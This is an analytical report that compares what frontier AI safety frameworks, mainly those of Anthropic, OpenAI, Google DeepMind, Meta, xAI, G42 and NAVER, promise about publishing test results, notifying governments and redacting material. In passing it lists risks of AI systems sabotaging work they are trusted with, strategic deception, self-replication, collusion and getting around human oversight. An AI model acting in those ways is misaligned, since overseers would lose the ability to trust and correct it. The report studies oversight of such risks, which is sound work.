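# Disclosure, government reporting and amendment provisions in frontier AI safety frameworks across countries

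## What are frontier safety frameworks, and which developers have one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. The usual risks are that models will help with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks, or escape human control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

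Most frameworks centre on an if-then rule. The developer picks a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, tests its models against it, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds covers a model that could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI itself judges whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the remaining risk is low enough.

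This is why the clauses on disclosure, government reporting and amendment matter. Outsiders can check a developer's judgement only if the developer publishes something about its tests, and a government can respond to a dangerous finding only if someone reports it. Disclosure and reporting commitments don't help much if the developer can change the framework without announcing it.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea of these frameworks to METR's own 2023 proposal. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve developers had one. All twelve frameworks address accountability and updates, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. For large developers the practice is no longer purely voluntary, because a California law, SB 53, has required them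 since January 2026 to publish a framework and comply with it.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of the twelve frameworks date from after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which include a promise to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies, Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China, joined days before that deadline (MLex, 2025). Seven of the twenty signatories are based in China, South Korea or the Gulf states. "Non-Western" is purely geographical shorthand for developers in those places.

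The seventh of eight numbered paragraphs covers transparency. Signatories first promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, which cover risk assessment, thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information, "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The paragraph does not specify who judges what is disproportionate, so in practice each company decides for itself.

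Under the rest of the paragraph, signatories should still give "trusted actors", including their home governments, more detailed information that the public does not see. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. That country is the United Arab Emirates for G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; South Korea for NAVER, an internet company; and China for Zhipu, an AI developer now known as Z.ai. A company can therefore comply fully with the text without giving this information to any foreign government, even that of a country where millions of people use its models.

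Signatories are also to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, again including home governments "as appropriate". They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. If a company's approach changes, it promises public updates that give its reasons. This promise covers the company's whole approach to the commitments, so a company that amends its framework must explain the change as well as publish the new text.

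### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. Seven months later, the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) launched a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Its seventeen signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments.

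The six commitments cover safety teams and risk management, testing before release, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research on frontier safety. Under the transparency commitment, companies undertake to disclose their safety governance measures proactively, to give clear information about a model's abilities, fields of use and limitations, and to inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". The wording is less hedged than the Seoul paragraph, since it has no exception for trade secrets. It is also easy to satisfy, because a paragraph in a service agreement might be enough.

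The Chinese text doesn't include a promise to publish a framework. The signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to say publicly where those baselines lie or what they will do when a model passes one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, regards this as the main difference in substance: the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and the steps that follow when a model reaches them, while the Chinese ones go further on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases. He also sees in both a push for transparency towards governments as well as the public, though this is hard to find in the wording of the Chinese commitments, which mention "all stakeholders" but never governments.

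The government is connected to the scheme through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that works closely with the alliance. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to send it details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models and encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. The commitments have no binding enforcement, so this was only a request, though it came from a body close to a ministry.

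Less reached the public. A July 2025 update came with a website summarising 43 common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called relatively generic and short on detail about individual companies. The update also added a commitment on international exchange and a line on the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. Five companies joined, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms firm ZTE. Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek stayed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest's *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found it conspicuously absent from the second round, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, lists it as a signatory of the updated text.

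None of this replaces Chinese law. Developers there must also file safety documents with regulators, whatever they have promised voluntarily.

### Who has published a framework

The table shows the status of the twenty Seoul signatories by country. It starts from the late-2025 list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Country | Published a framework | Signed at Seoul or later, no framework on METR's list |
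|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | NAVER | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nine of eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with two of seven non-Western ones. Two entries in the right-hand column need a qualification. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, which METR does not count as a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published what METR describes as a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on the device itself.

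Some of the American frameworks have changed since that list. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023. Google DeepMind and Meta both released new versions in April 2026. As of 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

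Non-Western companies have shown no comparable movement. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and recommended that each write one. It also found none from Mistral, so the gap is not limited to Asia and the Gulf. No framework has surfaced since from MiniMax, 01.AI or the Technology Innovation Institute, nor from Tencent or ByteDance, which did not sign the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* did report in October 2026 that ByteDance has a new safety department.

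Z.ai has come closest to a framework in practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how, in August 2026, Z.ai published its GLM-5.3 model's scores on two cybersecurity tests and held back the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, for two weeks of evaluation with security partners. This disclosure covered one model. A framework would tell outsiders in advance which scores lead to a delay and whether the next model will get the same treatment. Even this kind of disclosure is uncommon in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading developers.

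The non-Western sample consists of only two company frameworks, G42's and NAVER's, and neither is Chinese. With so few documents, one company's drafting habits can easily be mistaken for a regional trait. The two frameworks also differ considerably. G42 has capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, whereas NAVER organises its framework around loss of control and misuse, and METR does not list it as having capability thresholds. Any comparison with the nine American frameworks therefore has to treat G42 and NAVER separately.

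### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

China has one document that looks like a frontier safety framework. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, automated AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It sets red lines that no model should cross, and "yellow lines" that serve as early warning indicators. A companion report applied the framework to 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. In February 2026 the lab updated the report to version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

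Unlike a company's framework, the Shanghai document does not commit a particular company to anything. Anthropic's policy makes promises about its own models, and readers can later check whether Anthropic kept them. Concordia AI describes the Shanghai document as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, so if it recommends reporting a dangerous finding, no particular company has thereby agreed to do so. Shanghai AI Lab trains its own models, which blurs the distinction slightly, but the document still advises a whole industry rather than making commitments about the lab's own products. It is good evidence of what Chinese safety researchers think developers should do but poor evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek will do, so counting it as a third non-Western company framework would be a mistake.

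### Four questions for reading a clause

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score only 54% on the study's scale, triple the current median.

To understand a clause, it helps to ask who receives the information, what they receive, when they receive it, and how firm the wording is. The firmness depends mostly on the verb. A developer that says it "will" publish its test results has made a promise. If it says it "aims to" publish them, it has stated an intention and can fail to publish without breaking its word, and if it says it "may" publish them, it has made no commitment.

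Under the Seoul commitments, when information is too sensitive for the public, companies "should still share more detailed information" with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

The recipients are trusted actors, a group that includes home governments. But a company that briefed only a private testing firm could argue that it had shared the information with a trusted actor and that a government briefing was not "appropriate". The information should be more detailed than the public version, but there is no minimum, so full test results would qualify and a two-page summary might too. The sentence sets no deadline, so a briefing a year after release would satisfy it as well as one the week before. The wording is also weak because it uses "should", where the promise of public transparency uses "will", and because "as appropriate" lets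 the company decide when the sentence applies.

A company could therefore tell its government nothing about a dangerous model and still reasonably argue that it had kept this commitment. This invented clause is only slightly longer and answers all four questions: "We will send the national AI safety institute our test results within 72 hours of finding that a model has crossed a threshold."

The question about firmness is less useful for translated texts. In English, the Chinese commitments are written as imperatives ("Enhance model transparency"), with no "will" or "should" to indicate how firm they are. The other three questions, about recipient, content and timing, therefore matter more. The fifth commitment names the public as a recipient and potential risks as the content, but sets no time for disclosure.

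## What do the frameworks promise to publish about tests of their models?

A developer can publish its framework, a periodic report on the whole company's safety work, or the test results of a particular model. Suppose a company releases a new model, and a biologist wants to know whether it could help a novice make a dangerous virus. She can learn from the framework what level of ability the company regards as dangerous. She might also learn from a company-wide report that the company ran biological tests that year and has a committee to review them. But she needs the model's own results to find out how close it came to the dangerous level.

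Anthropic and OpenAI promise to publish test results for individual models, but G42 and NAVER do not. G42 promises a company-wide report every year, and NAVER promises to share its safety work "regularly".

Older comparisons of these promises can mislead because the frameworks change often. METR's December 2025 compilation uses NAVER's first framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had no Risk Reports. NAVER published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) on 7 July 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect the next day.

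### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI has two frameworks in force, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May 2026. The second explains how OpenAI's practices fit new laws. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

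In the announcement, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and says that the newer governance framework applies the relevant parts of it. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so it would cover a $5 billion cyberattack that the Preparedness Framework would not. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

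Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "will release" information about its results for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each risk area it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and the reasons for the deployment decision. For models beyond the High threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, it will also describe the safeguards. This is fairly specific about content for a publication clause, but it sets no deadline and doesn't define "major", although the framework does specify which deployments OpenAI has to test.

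OpenAI gives the missing timing in its governance framework, where it states that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". A system card is a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Together, the two documents amount to a promise to publish test results at launch, though the sentence about timing describes what OpenAI does and doesn't use the word "will".

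OpenAI also records its results in a Safety and Security Model Report, its name for what SB 53 calls a transparency report. Every six months it decides whether to update the report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model meets the EU code's test for being similarly safe or safer. OpenAI could therefore review a report twice in a year without updating it.

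OpenAI may soon change its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework, on the safety of training runs, as work in progress. No replacement for the April 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework has appeared, so its publication clause still applies.

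### What Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all models publicly available on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic promises to document the evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place, and how well those safeguards work.

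In the report, Anthropic must also estimate, for each threat, the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes a model has crossed a capability threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. OpenAI's clause requires it to give its reasons for a deployment decision, but not to publish an estimate of the remaining risk.

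Anthropic and OpenAI both have disclosure rules for when they justify a decision by pointing to competitors. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rival models already impose the same risk, its report must compare its abilities and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to alert the public. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change. It must also share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger. These clauses matter because a company under competitive pressure has a motive to relax its rules quietly.

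Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must look back at the previous one. Anthropic has to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from what it had described, including temporary lapses. It must also discuss any decision made between reports to use a risky new model internally. This is perhaps the most useful requirement for outsiders, because they can compare successive reports and ask about discrepancies.

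Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the work they are trusted with, and automated research. It does not require them to cover cyberattacks, though Anthropic can add them. OpenAI's promise on cybersecurity is firmer because its framework names cybersecurity as a tracked area and promises evaluations for each tracked area.

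The schedule also means the public could wait about seven months for a Risk Report that covers a new model. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, the report published 30 days later can leave it out, and the next report might not appear for another six months. To limit this problem, Anthropic promises an extra analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. For other models, the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing anything on the day of release. It describes system cards as documents that accompany new models but doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing them.

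### Models that the public cannot use yet

A model can be dangerous before its release, because someone could steal it or it could misbehave while employees use it to build the next one. Of the four companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's sets a deadline for telling the public about such a model. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular Risk Reports must also cover such models, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

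The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no limit on how long Anthropic may take to reach it. The clause also covers only some dangers. It would not apply to an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but no more likely to sabotage anything or speed up research.

OpenAI's publication promises depend on deployment. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, but OpenAI does not promise to announce when a model still in development reaches that threshold. OpenAI therefore did more than its publication clause required when it announced Astra's rating before release. The governance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

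### What the companies can leave out

Anthropic says it may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to comply with legal obligations, to protect intellectual property or personal privacy, or to protect public safety by withholding information that someone could exploit.

Of the grounds for redaction in Anthropic's policy, public safety and privacy are narrow and easy to defend, but legal obligations and intellectual property are broader than they look. "Legal obligations" include contracts with third parties, so Anthropic can create a reason for secrecy by signing a confidentiality clause. Intellectual property extends to "other confidential business information", which could cover much of what a safety researcher would want to know about how Anthropic trained a model. The list is also open-ended, because the policy says the grounds "include but are not limited to" these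 four. The only general limit is a stated intention that Anthropic "will aim to minimize redactions".

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises that it "will disclose the existence of each redaction" in the public report. It only aims to give a brief reason for each, and warns that in many cases the reason will be very high-level. According to the policy's changelog, this disclosure duty is new, although the previous Risk Report had already met it. The duty is modest but useful, because a reader who sees that Anthropic has cut a passage from the section on biological tests can ask about it and trust the rest of the section a little less.

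OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". These grounds resemble Anthropic's, and "such as" leaves the list just as open. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't promise to mark where it has cut something. Omissions would be even harder to notice if OpenAI replaced ten pages of test results with a one-paragraph summary, because there would be no blacked-out lines.

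NAVER's framework has no redaction clause, but it hardly needs one. A company that has not promised test results can simply leave them out.

### When outsiders must see the full report

Redactions would worry readers less if an independent reviewer had seen the full text. Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of public outside review for its Risk Reports, which it describes as an experiment. It requires this review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

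Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly owes much to automation. Version 3.4 clarifies that the second condition is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools. The threshold is very high, and the ability to help a small team make a biological weapon would not be enough to cross it.

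A report is significantly redacted if a reader of only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with ...". Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that appoints board members) decide whether a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version omits too much. Until version 3.4 of the policy, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report.

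Because a review is required only when both conditions hold, Anthropic could redact most of a report on a model below the research threshold without triggering one. This is a gap in the policy, though the Trust can address it by demanding a review, as it can for any report. The Trust may ask for a private review, however, and the public might then learn nothing from it. Anthropic could also publish a nearly complete report on a model far above the threshold without a review, which is reasonable because outsiders could judge the report for themselves.

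When a full review happens, the terms are strong. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend on the company for their survival. The Trust must approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. They also assess the redactions, including whether any removed text is relevant to a disagreement they have with the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, and they can criticise the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

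The reviewers can't stop Anthropic from acting, though. The chief executive and the policy officer approve the report and decide what to do with the model. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board, and their comments may well arrive after Anthropic has acted. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier but has not committed to do so.

OpenAI's outside experts may test a model or try to break its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's outside reviewers examine the company's written case for going ahead. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The governance framework says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI does not promise in either document to publish what the outsiders find.

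Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, reported that G42 will undergo external reviews every year to ensure compliance, with no condition about how capable its models are. This resembles another clause in Anthropic's policy, under which an outside party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Such a review can establish that a company held the meetings and wrote the reports it promised, but whether a model is safe is a separate question, which Anthropic's procedural review expressly leaves aside. NAVER says only that it seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions.

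### The company-wide reports of G42 and NAVER

G42's published summary of its framework lists "public disclosure of the Framework and annual transparency reports" among its commitments. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) adds that G42 plans to write transparency reports for internal readers as well as the public. According to Aletihad, the public report is to include the main safety insights and risk assessments.

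G42's promise makes the recipient and the yearly interval clear, whereas OpenAI sets no fixed yearly date for updates to its model reports. The content is much less clear, because "key safety insights" could mean a table of scores for every model or a few pages about staff training. G42's *Publications* page lists a report from October 2025, eight months after the framework. Its title, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, suggests a wider subject than severe risks from frontier models, and its foreword mentions fairness and inclusion alongside safety. Such a report can satisfy the promise without including any biological or cybersecurity scores.

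G42's public commitment doesn't cover results for individual models. This is a little surprising, because G42 says it tests models against its capability thresholds throughout their lifecycle. METR also lists G42's framework among the seven that address full capability elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough to avoid underestimating it. So G42 should have the kind of meaningful results that Anthropic and OpenAI promise to publish.

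NAVER's new framework, version 2.0, is mostly about services that may combine several models from inside and outside the company, such as its shopping agent. It sorts risks by who might suffer (users, other members of society, or the wider ecosystem of AI services) and by what needs protection (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). It still has no capability thresholds, and it drops the earlier version's category for loss of control.

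NAVER promises an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards for any service in a high-risk field with a high expected impact. It uses its evaluation results to decide whether a service meets its safety standards. But the framework doesn't specify what score a service needs, and NAVER doesn't promise to publish the assessments.

NAVER promises to share "our AI Safety activities and outcomes" regularly, "through publications such as the NAVER AI Safety Progress Report". "Regularly" sets no interval, so a report every three years would arguably comply. "Outcomes" could include test results, but it could equally refer to the opening of NAVER's safety centre in March 2026. "Such as" means that NAVER could replace the progress report with another kind of publication.

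NAVER makes its firmer promises to the people who use its products. It will explain how a service uses AI, and it will add an easily recognisable notice to generated content, such as a fake photograph, that could mislead or harm people because they can't easily tell it from the real thing. Neither promise helps a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do.

The Shanghai AI Lab framework doesn't add a Chinese entry to this comparison, because it binds no company.

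| Document | Recipient | Content | Timing | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Public; outside reviewers in some cases | Risk assessment with test results for each covered model | Every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models | "Will publish", but Anthropic judges what is "significant" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Public | Scope of tests, evaluations by risk area, reasons for deployment | None stated | "Will release", for "major deployments" only |
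| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Public, through system cards or other reports | "Details" of risk assessments | At launch | Describes current practice |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Public | Company-wide transparency report | Every year | Firm on the report, vague on what goes into it |
| NAVER, AI Safety Framework 2.0 | Users and the public | Safety "activities and outcomes" | "Regularly" | Describes current practice |

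Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses are a poor guide to those of other American companies. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have accountability provisions, but METR uses that label for any kind of internal or external oversight. A company could qualify by having a board committee and an outside auditor, without promising to publish any test scores.

xAI's framework is a good example of why the wording matters. METR notes that xAI relies on numerical benchmarks far more than most developers do, and numbers are the easiest kind of threshold for an outsider to check. Yet the framework introduces them as thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize". Even if xAI published every score, a reader could not be sure that a bad one would lead to anything.

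## When do the frameworks promise to tell a government?

Some test results are too dangerous to publish in full. If a developer finds that its model can help a novice make a particular virus, publishing the details might also help novices make it. The developer can tell a government privately instead, so that officials can prepare or ask the developer to delay the model's release.

Few developers promise to notify a government. Anthropic used to promise to notify the US government but dropped the clause in 2026, and Google DeepMind only "aims" to share information. OpenAI's clause covers incidents that have already happened rather than findings about what a model could do. G42 and NAVER promise cooperation in general terms.

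### The notice that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. ASL-2, the default set, included training models to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting dangerous outputs, and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves.

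A model needed stronger safeguards than ASL-2 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic's tests could not show that a model was safely below these thresholds, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed them. The government could therefore have received a notice before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

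Anthropic's policy clearly defined what would trigger a notice and firmly committed the company to sending one, but it let the company choose any relevant federal agency as the recipient. It set no deadline, so a notice sent months after release would have complied, and it didn't specify what the notice had to contain. The policy also had no threshold for cyberattacks, only a promise to keep assessing them, so a model that was unusually good at hacking would not necessarily have triggered a notice.

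In a footnote, Anthropic also said that it would "likely" share details of its evaluations with a US government entity, instead of publishing a summary, for models it did not release to the public. This was a forecast rather than a promise, but it covered the models about which the public would learn least.

The clause was still in force in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute listed it in a comparison of companies' reporting commitments, but it is absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic's changelog doesn't list the removal of a government notice among the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4, so the clause very probably disappeared with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic describes that version in the changelog only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate announcement for its reasoning.

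The policy's new structure may partly explain the change. Anthropic no longer uses AI Safety Levels to define what future models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. The old trigger had also become much less useful as a warning. Anthropic now treats ASL-3 protections as something to maintain or improve, so officials would learn little from a notice that a new model needed more than ASL-2. But neither is a reason to drop the promise. Anthropic could have kept it and written a better trigger, such as a model crossing one of the thresholds in the new policy.

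Version 3.4 still mentions policymakers, but mostly as recipients of advice. For example, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways AI could help create novel biological weapons, and to share recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Officials might find this very useful, but they would not necessarily learn what a particular model can do.

### Does Anthropic's compliance framework replace it?

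Anthropic now uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53. For about two months, Anthropic had both this framework and the voluntary notice.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework sets out how Anthropic identifies "AI Events" and decides whether they are serious or critical incidents under the law. An incident commander is notified, a response team assembles, and Anthropic reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. The deadlines are an improvement on the old notice, which had none.

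The incident procedure doesn't cover the same cases, though. Suppose Anthropic's tests show that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody has misused it. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to notify the government. The incident procedure may not require a report, because nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's 30-day rule for risky internal models doesn't apply either, because it leaves out biological weapons. California officials may still receive some of this information through the risk summaries that state law requires, but Anthropic's own policy no longer includes a promise to share it.

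### Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI

Of the clauses still in place, Google DeepMind's is the most similar to Anthropic's. It applies when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold, and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google DeepMind then aims to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities where this will make frontier AI safer. The Future of Life Institute found that the clause remained in the framework from version 2.0 to version 3.0. Google DeepMind quoted it in its 2026 survey answers to the institute, after publishing version 3.1.

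The word "unmitigated" matters at least as much as "aim". If a model crosses a threshold but Google DeepMind judges its safeguards good enough, the clause doesn't apply, and Google DeepMind need not tell any government about the model. Anthropic's old notice applied whenever a model needed stronger safeguards, even if they were already in place. This difference matters because a government may want to check whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind also makes sharing subject to confidentiality, security and "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", and sets no deadline. But its clause isn't limited to the US government and doesn't require the model to have been released.

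Meta will regularly assess whether its internal use of frontier models could lead to a catastrophe, and will give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute found no government notification commitment from Meta in November 2025, so this one is new. It also closely resembles a legal duty. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), lists summaries of this kind among the reports that California law requires. Even so, officials could learn about a dangerous model from a regular summary before any incident. The weakness is that Meta decides when a summary is appropriate.

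Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI determines after a safety incident whether the law requires a report, or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary commitments. If the law requires a report, OpenAI will submit it to the appropriate authorities by the legal deadline. The clause therefore commits OpenAI only to reports the law already requires and leaves any other outreach to its discretion.

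A worrying test result would not normally count as an incident, so it might never start this process. OpenAI publicly announced when Astra reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and officials could read the announcement. But OpenAI said in the 2026 survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body when a model exceeds its limits. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

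xAI's framework leaves even more room, since xAI only "may" notify law enforcement. The choice of recipient is also limiting. Police can investigate a crime or try to stop an attack, but they are not an obvious audience for the news that a model has become much better at biology. The Future of Life Institute recorded no government notification commitment from xAI, which is a fair reading of "may".

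A government can also learn about a model by testing it. In its survey answers, OpenAI mentions testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and says that some of the findings stay private at the testers' request. Officials who have run their own tests have less need for a notification clause, but only for the models they get to test, and OpenAI doesn't promise outside testing for every model.

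Separately, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, so a competitor might hear about a dangerous capability before any government does. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared.

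### Why general cooperation is weaker

G42 promises to engage with government agencies on standards. NAVER describes working with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, to take part in global discussions on AI safety and share its experience. It also works with government bodies to bring outside perspectives into its framework, but there the information flows from the government to NAVER.

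Neither kind of cooperation depends on what a company finds. If NAVER discovered that one of its services gives dangerous medical advice, it could meet the AI Safety Institute every month to discuss evaluation methods, never mention the problem, and still have cooperated as its framework describes.

A promise to report a named finding is stronger than a promise to engage on standards because outsiders can eventually check it. If a company publishes a test result, a journalist or legislator can ask when the company first knew and whether it told the government. A company can keep a promise to engage on standards by attending a meeting, so outsiders have no comparable question to ask.

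Cooperation still makes a notice more useful, though it doesn't make a company any more likely to send one. An agency that already works with that company will know whom to call in an emergency and will probably understand a warning better. A notice to an office with no technical staff might achieve very little.

NAVER would also find it hard to write a notification clause, because its current framework has no capability thresholds to serve as triggers. The teams that run a service follow guidance from NAVER's AI Safety Center, and the board of directors makes the final decisions, but the framework doesn't require anyone to report a bad result outside the company.

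The Shanghai AI Lab framework adds no Chinese promise to these, since it binds no company.

| Document | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Model needs protections above ASL-2 | A relevant US government entity | None | "Will notify" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No clause | None | None | No promise |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk | Appropriate government authorities | None | "Aim to share" |
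| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Regular assessment of risks from internal use | Relevant authorities | None stated | "As appropriate" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Safety incident | Appropriate authorities | Set by law | Firm only where the law requires a report |
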